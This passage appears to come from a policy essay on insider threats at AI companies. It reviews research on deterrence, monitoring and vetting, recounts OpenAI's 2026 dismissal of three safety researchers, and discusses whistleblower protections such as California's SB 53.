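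*User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) studied individuals instead. It asked 269 computer users at eight companies to read short stories about misuse, such as looking at data without permission, and say how likely they would be to do the same. People who were aware of their employer's security policies, training and monitoring expected punishment to be more certain and more severe, and so were less willing to break the rules.

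The severity of punishment mattered more than its certainty in this study. Criminologists usually find the reverse, and the previous evidence on outsiders also suggested the reverse. An office worker with a salary and a mortgage may have more to lose from a severe penalty than a teenager with a booter account. It is also easier to imagine being fired than to estimate the odds of getting caught, so a questionnaire may exaggerate the importance of severity. A later review of studies of deterrence in computer security found conflicting results (D'Arcy and Herath, 2011).

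The larger problem is that D'Arcy and colleagues measured stated intentions. Employees may not admit what they would do, or may not know. An employee's claim that they would never look up a colleague's salary is also very weak evidence about whether they would take a model to a new employer.

Better evidence about behaviour comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined 392 restaurants whose owners had installed software that looked for signs of theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, which allowed a comparison between those that had it and those that did not yet. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour rather than because thieves left. Monitoring may deter model theft less well, because someone who copies a model may need to succeed only once, whereas a waiter who steals a little every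 week has many chances to get caught.

Monitoring can also increase misconduct. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues gave about 200 American employees a set of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. The employees who were told this cheated more. The researchers think people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct, though the effect is weaker when they consider their treatment fair. The result may differ from that of the restaurant study because the restaurant software looked for one kind of misconduct that everybody knew was wrong, while watching everything an employee does expresses a more general distrust.

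CERT, the Carnegie Mellon centre that studied insider theft and sabotage, has also looked for alternatives to threats. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues argue that an employer can reduce the risk by making people more engaged in their work, better connected to colleagues and more confident that the organisation values their work and cares about their well-being. In a small survey, organisations where this confidence, called "perceived organisational support", was higher tended to have fewer insider incidents.

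The survey covered incidents rather than intentions, but it was exploratory, and the causation could be reversed. An organisation that has just suffered a theft may start treating its staff with suspicion, which would make them feel less supported. The idea that support deters insiders does fit what is known about saboteurs, most of whom had a grievance about work. If Tian Keyu, the former ByteDance intern, is telling the truth about his motives, a manager might have prevented the sabotage by settling the argument over computing power.

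Support from an employer is probably less likely to stop people who like the employer but believe that the work belongs to them. A clear agreement about who owns what, repeated when they resign, may be more useful than another bonus, though nobody has measured its effect on theft from AI companies.

### Vetting and false alarms

Vetting is meant to identify risky people before they get access. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the commercial checks that most technology companies use typically cover only criminal records and previous employment. They can't show whether an applicant has debts that make them vulnerable to blackmail or is in contact with a foreign intelligence service. They may not even confirm the applicant's identity. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote jobs at American companies.

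The agenda proposes adapting the government's security clearances for AI companies. Investigators would look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and would repeat the checks periodically. A company could require the full process for sensitive jobs or use only parts of it. The leaders and experts consulted for the agenda ranked the proposal tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their ten most important priorities.

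Security clearances have a mixed record. Snowden, Teixeira and Martin all held them. The Akhter brothers had criminal convictions that an ordinary background check should have found, so their case supports acting on the results of a basic check before paying for a better one. The agenda also cites Ding, who began copying files about three years after he joined Google. A check at hiring would probably have found nothing, but a later one might have found his talks with a Chinese start-up.

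Even a very accurate screen for insider thieves would mostly flag innocent people, as the warning signs of insider theft do. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and a screen that catches 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 50 innocent people, and each person flagged would have less than a 2 percent chance of being the thief. If the company repeated the screen every year and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 245 people at least once in five years.

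No known screen is that good. The US National Research Council made a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), using an optimistic estimate of how well lie detectors work. If an agency with 10,000 employees tested all of them and set the test to catch eight of its ten spies, almost 1,600 innocent people would fail. Setting the test to flag fewer people would reduce that to about 40, but eight of the spies would pass. American law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants.

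A second check can help. If the company in the example gave everyone on its list another test of the same accuracy, only about one innocent person would fail both tests for every two times it ran the exercise, and the chance of catching the thief would still be 81 percent. These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but an innocent person with relatives abroad and an unusual bank history may fail both.

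How the company uses the list matters as much as its length. Quietly checking whether the 50 people have copied any weights does them little harm. Suspending or questioning them gives 50 honest employees a grievance. If that made each of them 20 times as likely to become a thief as an average employee, whose chance in this example is 1 in 5,000, the company would create about 0.2 thieves for every 0.9 it caught. That would still be a net gain, before counting the harm to the people it wrongly accused.

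Vetting that focuses on foreign ties places most of this burden on foreign staff. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 employees are foreign and that they are five times as likely to steal as the others. Each foreign employee would still have only a 1 in 2,600 chance of being the thief, and there would be a 23 percent chance that the thief was not foreign. Nationality is therefore a poor guide even on an assumption very unfavourable to foreigners. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except in jobs with official security requirements.

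Suspicion of insiders would also make it harder for AI companies to recruit. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions came from China and 37 percent from the United States, based on where they earned their first degree. Fear of suspicion can drive Chinese researchers away. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after a government campaign against Chinese espionage. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The survey recorded feelings and intentions, and many of the scientists surely stayed.

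If vetting requires employees to report mental health treatment, some may avoid getting it, even though stress is one of the warning signs that vetting is meant to detect. Companies can limit all these drawbacks by thoroughly vetting only the few people who can copy the weights, which is another reason to keep that group small.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

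OpenAI apparently began to suspect a leak after a news article in September said that its new model, Astra, used a design that made its reasoning harder for people to follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says that the security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The company reportedly found that their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging service Signal were set to delete automatically.

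OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

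In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of the article and say they never knowingly went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They write that when they worked on the Hugging Face investigation, it had no precedent and OpenAI was still developing its rules.

Each gives a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He says that senior people at OpenAI knew about this work, that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

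Wang says OpenAI objected that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she was given access to the account for recruiting, asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it, and, when she clicked on a sensitive message by mistake, reported it within minutes. If that is accurate, prompt removal of her access would have protected both her and the executive.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published the messages. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate. A company can't protect its designs if staff may discuss them privately with anyone they trust, and it can't check what staff wrote in messages that delete themselves. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so using them is weak evidence of a leak. The two accounts could also be partly compatible, since Balesni may have removed everything he considered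 sensitive while OpenAI considered what remained sensitive too.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they are a poor deterrent because OpenAI hasn't given the details. A punishment discourages a particular act only if other people know what the act was. Korbak and colleagues write that everyone at the company is now "left guessing where the line is". An employee who doesn't know which conversations are forbidden can stay safe only by avoiding all of them, including those that OpenAI wants them to have. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out when he lost his job. That is sensible practice after a dismissal, but his colleagues may have seen it as a warning.

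Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and why that was grounds for firing them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter also cites a New York Times story about two other employees. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, the two had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that slowing the tests down would delay the models' release.

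If that story is correct, employees noticed the danger before any outsider did, and speaking up was part of the company's security. Fear of the security team could easily suppress such warnings. Suppose 20 people notice a problem and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 88 percent. If fear reduces each person's chance to 2 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 33 percent.

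How much surveillance a company needs depends on what it is protecting. To protect the weights, it can watch a small number of servers for large transfers, without reading anybody's messages. To stop leaks of know-how, it has to monitor what people write and say, which is also how they raise concerns. The public has more to fear from stolen weights than from a competitor learning a training method, so the monitoring most likely to silence dissent mainly protects the company's commercial secrets.

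### A lawful outlet

An employee who believes a model is dangerous can keep quiet, report it or break the rules. If reporting is safe and gets results, that employee has less reason to leak or sabotage anything. An employee with a grievance also has less reason to do so if the company has a way to settle it.

There is little direct evidence that reporting channels prevent insider attacks. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) comes closest. It examined internal reports at American public companies and found that firms whose staff made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines and settlements. This suggests that frequent reports are a sign of a healthy company. But firms that encourage reports may also be better managed in other ways, and the study didn't measure theft or sabotage.

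AI companies have not always made reporting concerns safe. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Such a promise protects only the company's reputation, whereas a promise to keep trade secrets helps to prevent theft.

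American law leaves large gaps in whistleblower protection. Most whistleblower laws protect private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and releasing a risky model may not be illegal. California's SB 53 goes further, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that it protects safety warnings only about catastrophic risks, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed whom it covers, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the servers and sees something alarming may have no protection.

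A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar measure as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would also cover contractors, who often have the same access as employees but less job security.

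Neither SB 53 nor the federal proposals would clearly have helped the three OpenAI researchers. They mainly protect reports to managers, regulators and other officials, but the dispute was about conversations with outside researchers. If protection extended to any outsider, an employee stealing secret designs could send them to a friend and call it a safety warning. A company can avoid much of this problem by naming the outside organisations that staff may talk to and saying what staff may share with them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for rules of this kind.

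The law can protect employees who report a danger and still punish those who steal the weights, because an employee can describe a danger without copying the model. A protected channel for such reports won't satisfy someone who wants revenge or believes the weights should be public. It may satisfy someone who mainly wants action, but only if somebody acts on the report. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI before the break-in had used the proper channel.

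Employees also need to believe that their reports are confidential. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give the person who made a report monthly updates. But if only five people have opened the document behind a complaint, the access logs may reveal who complained. The logs also help catch thieves, but a company that promises anonymity has to stop managers from searching them to identify whistleblowers.
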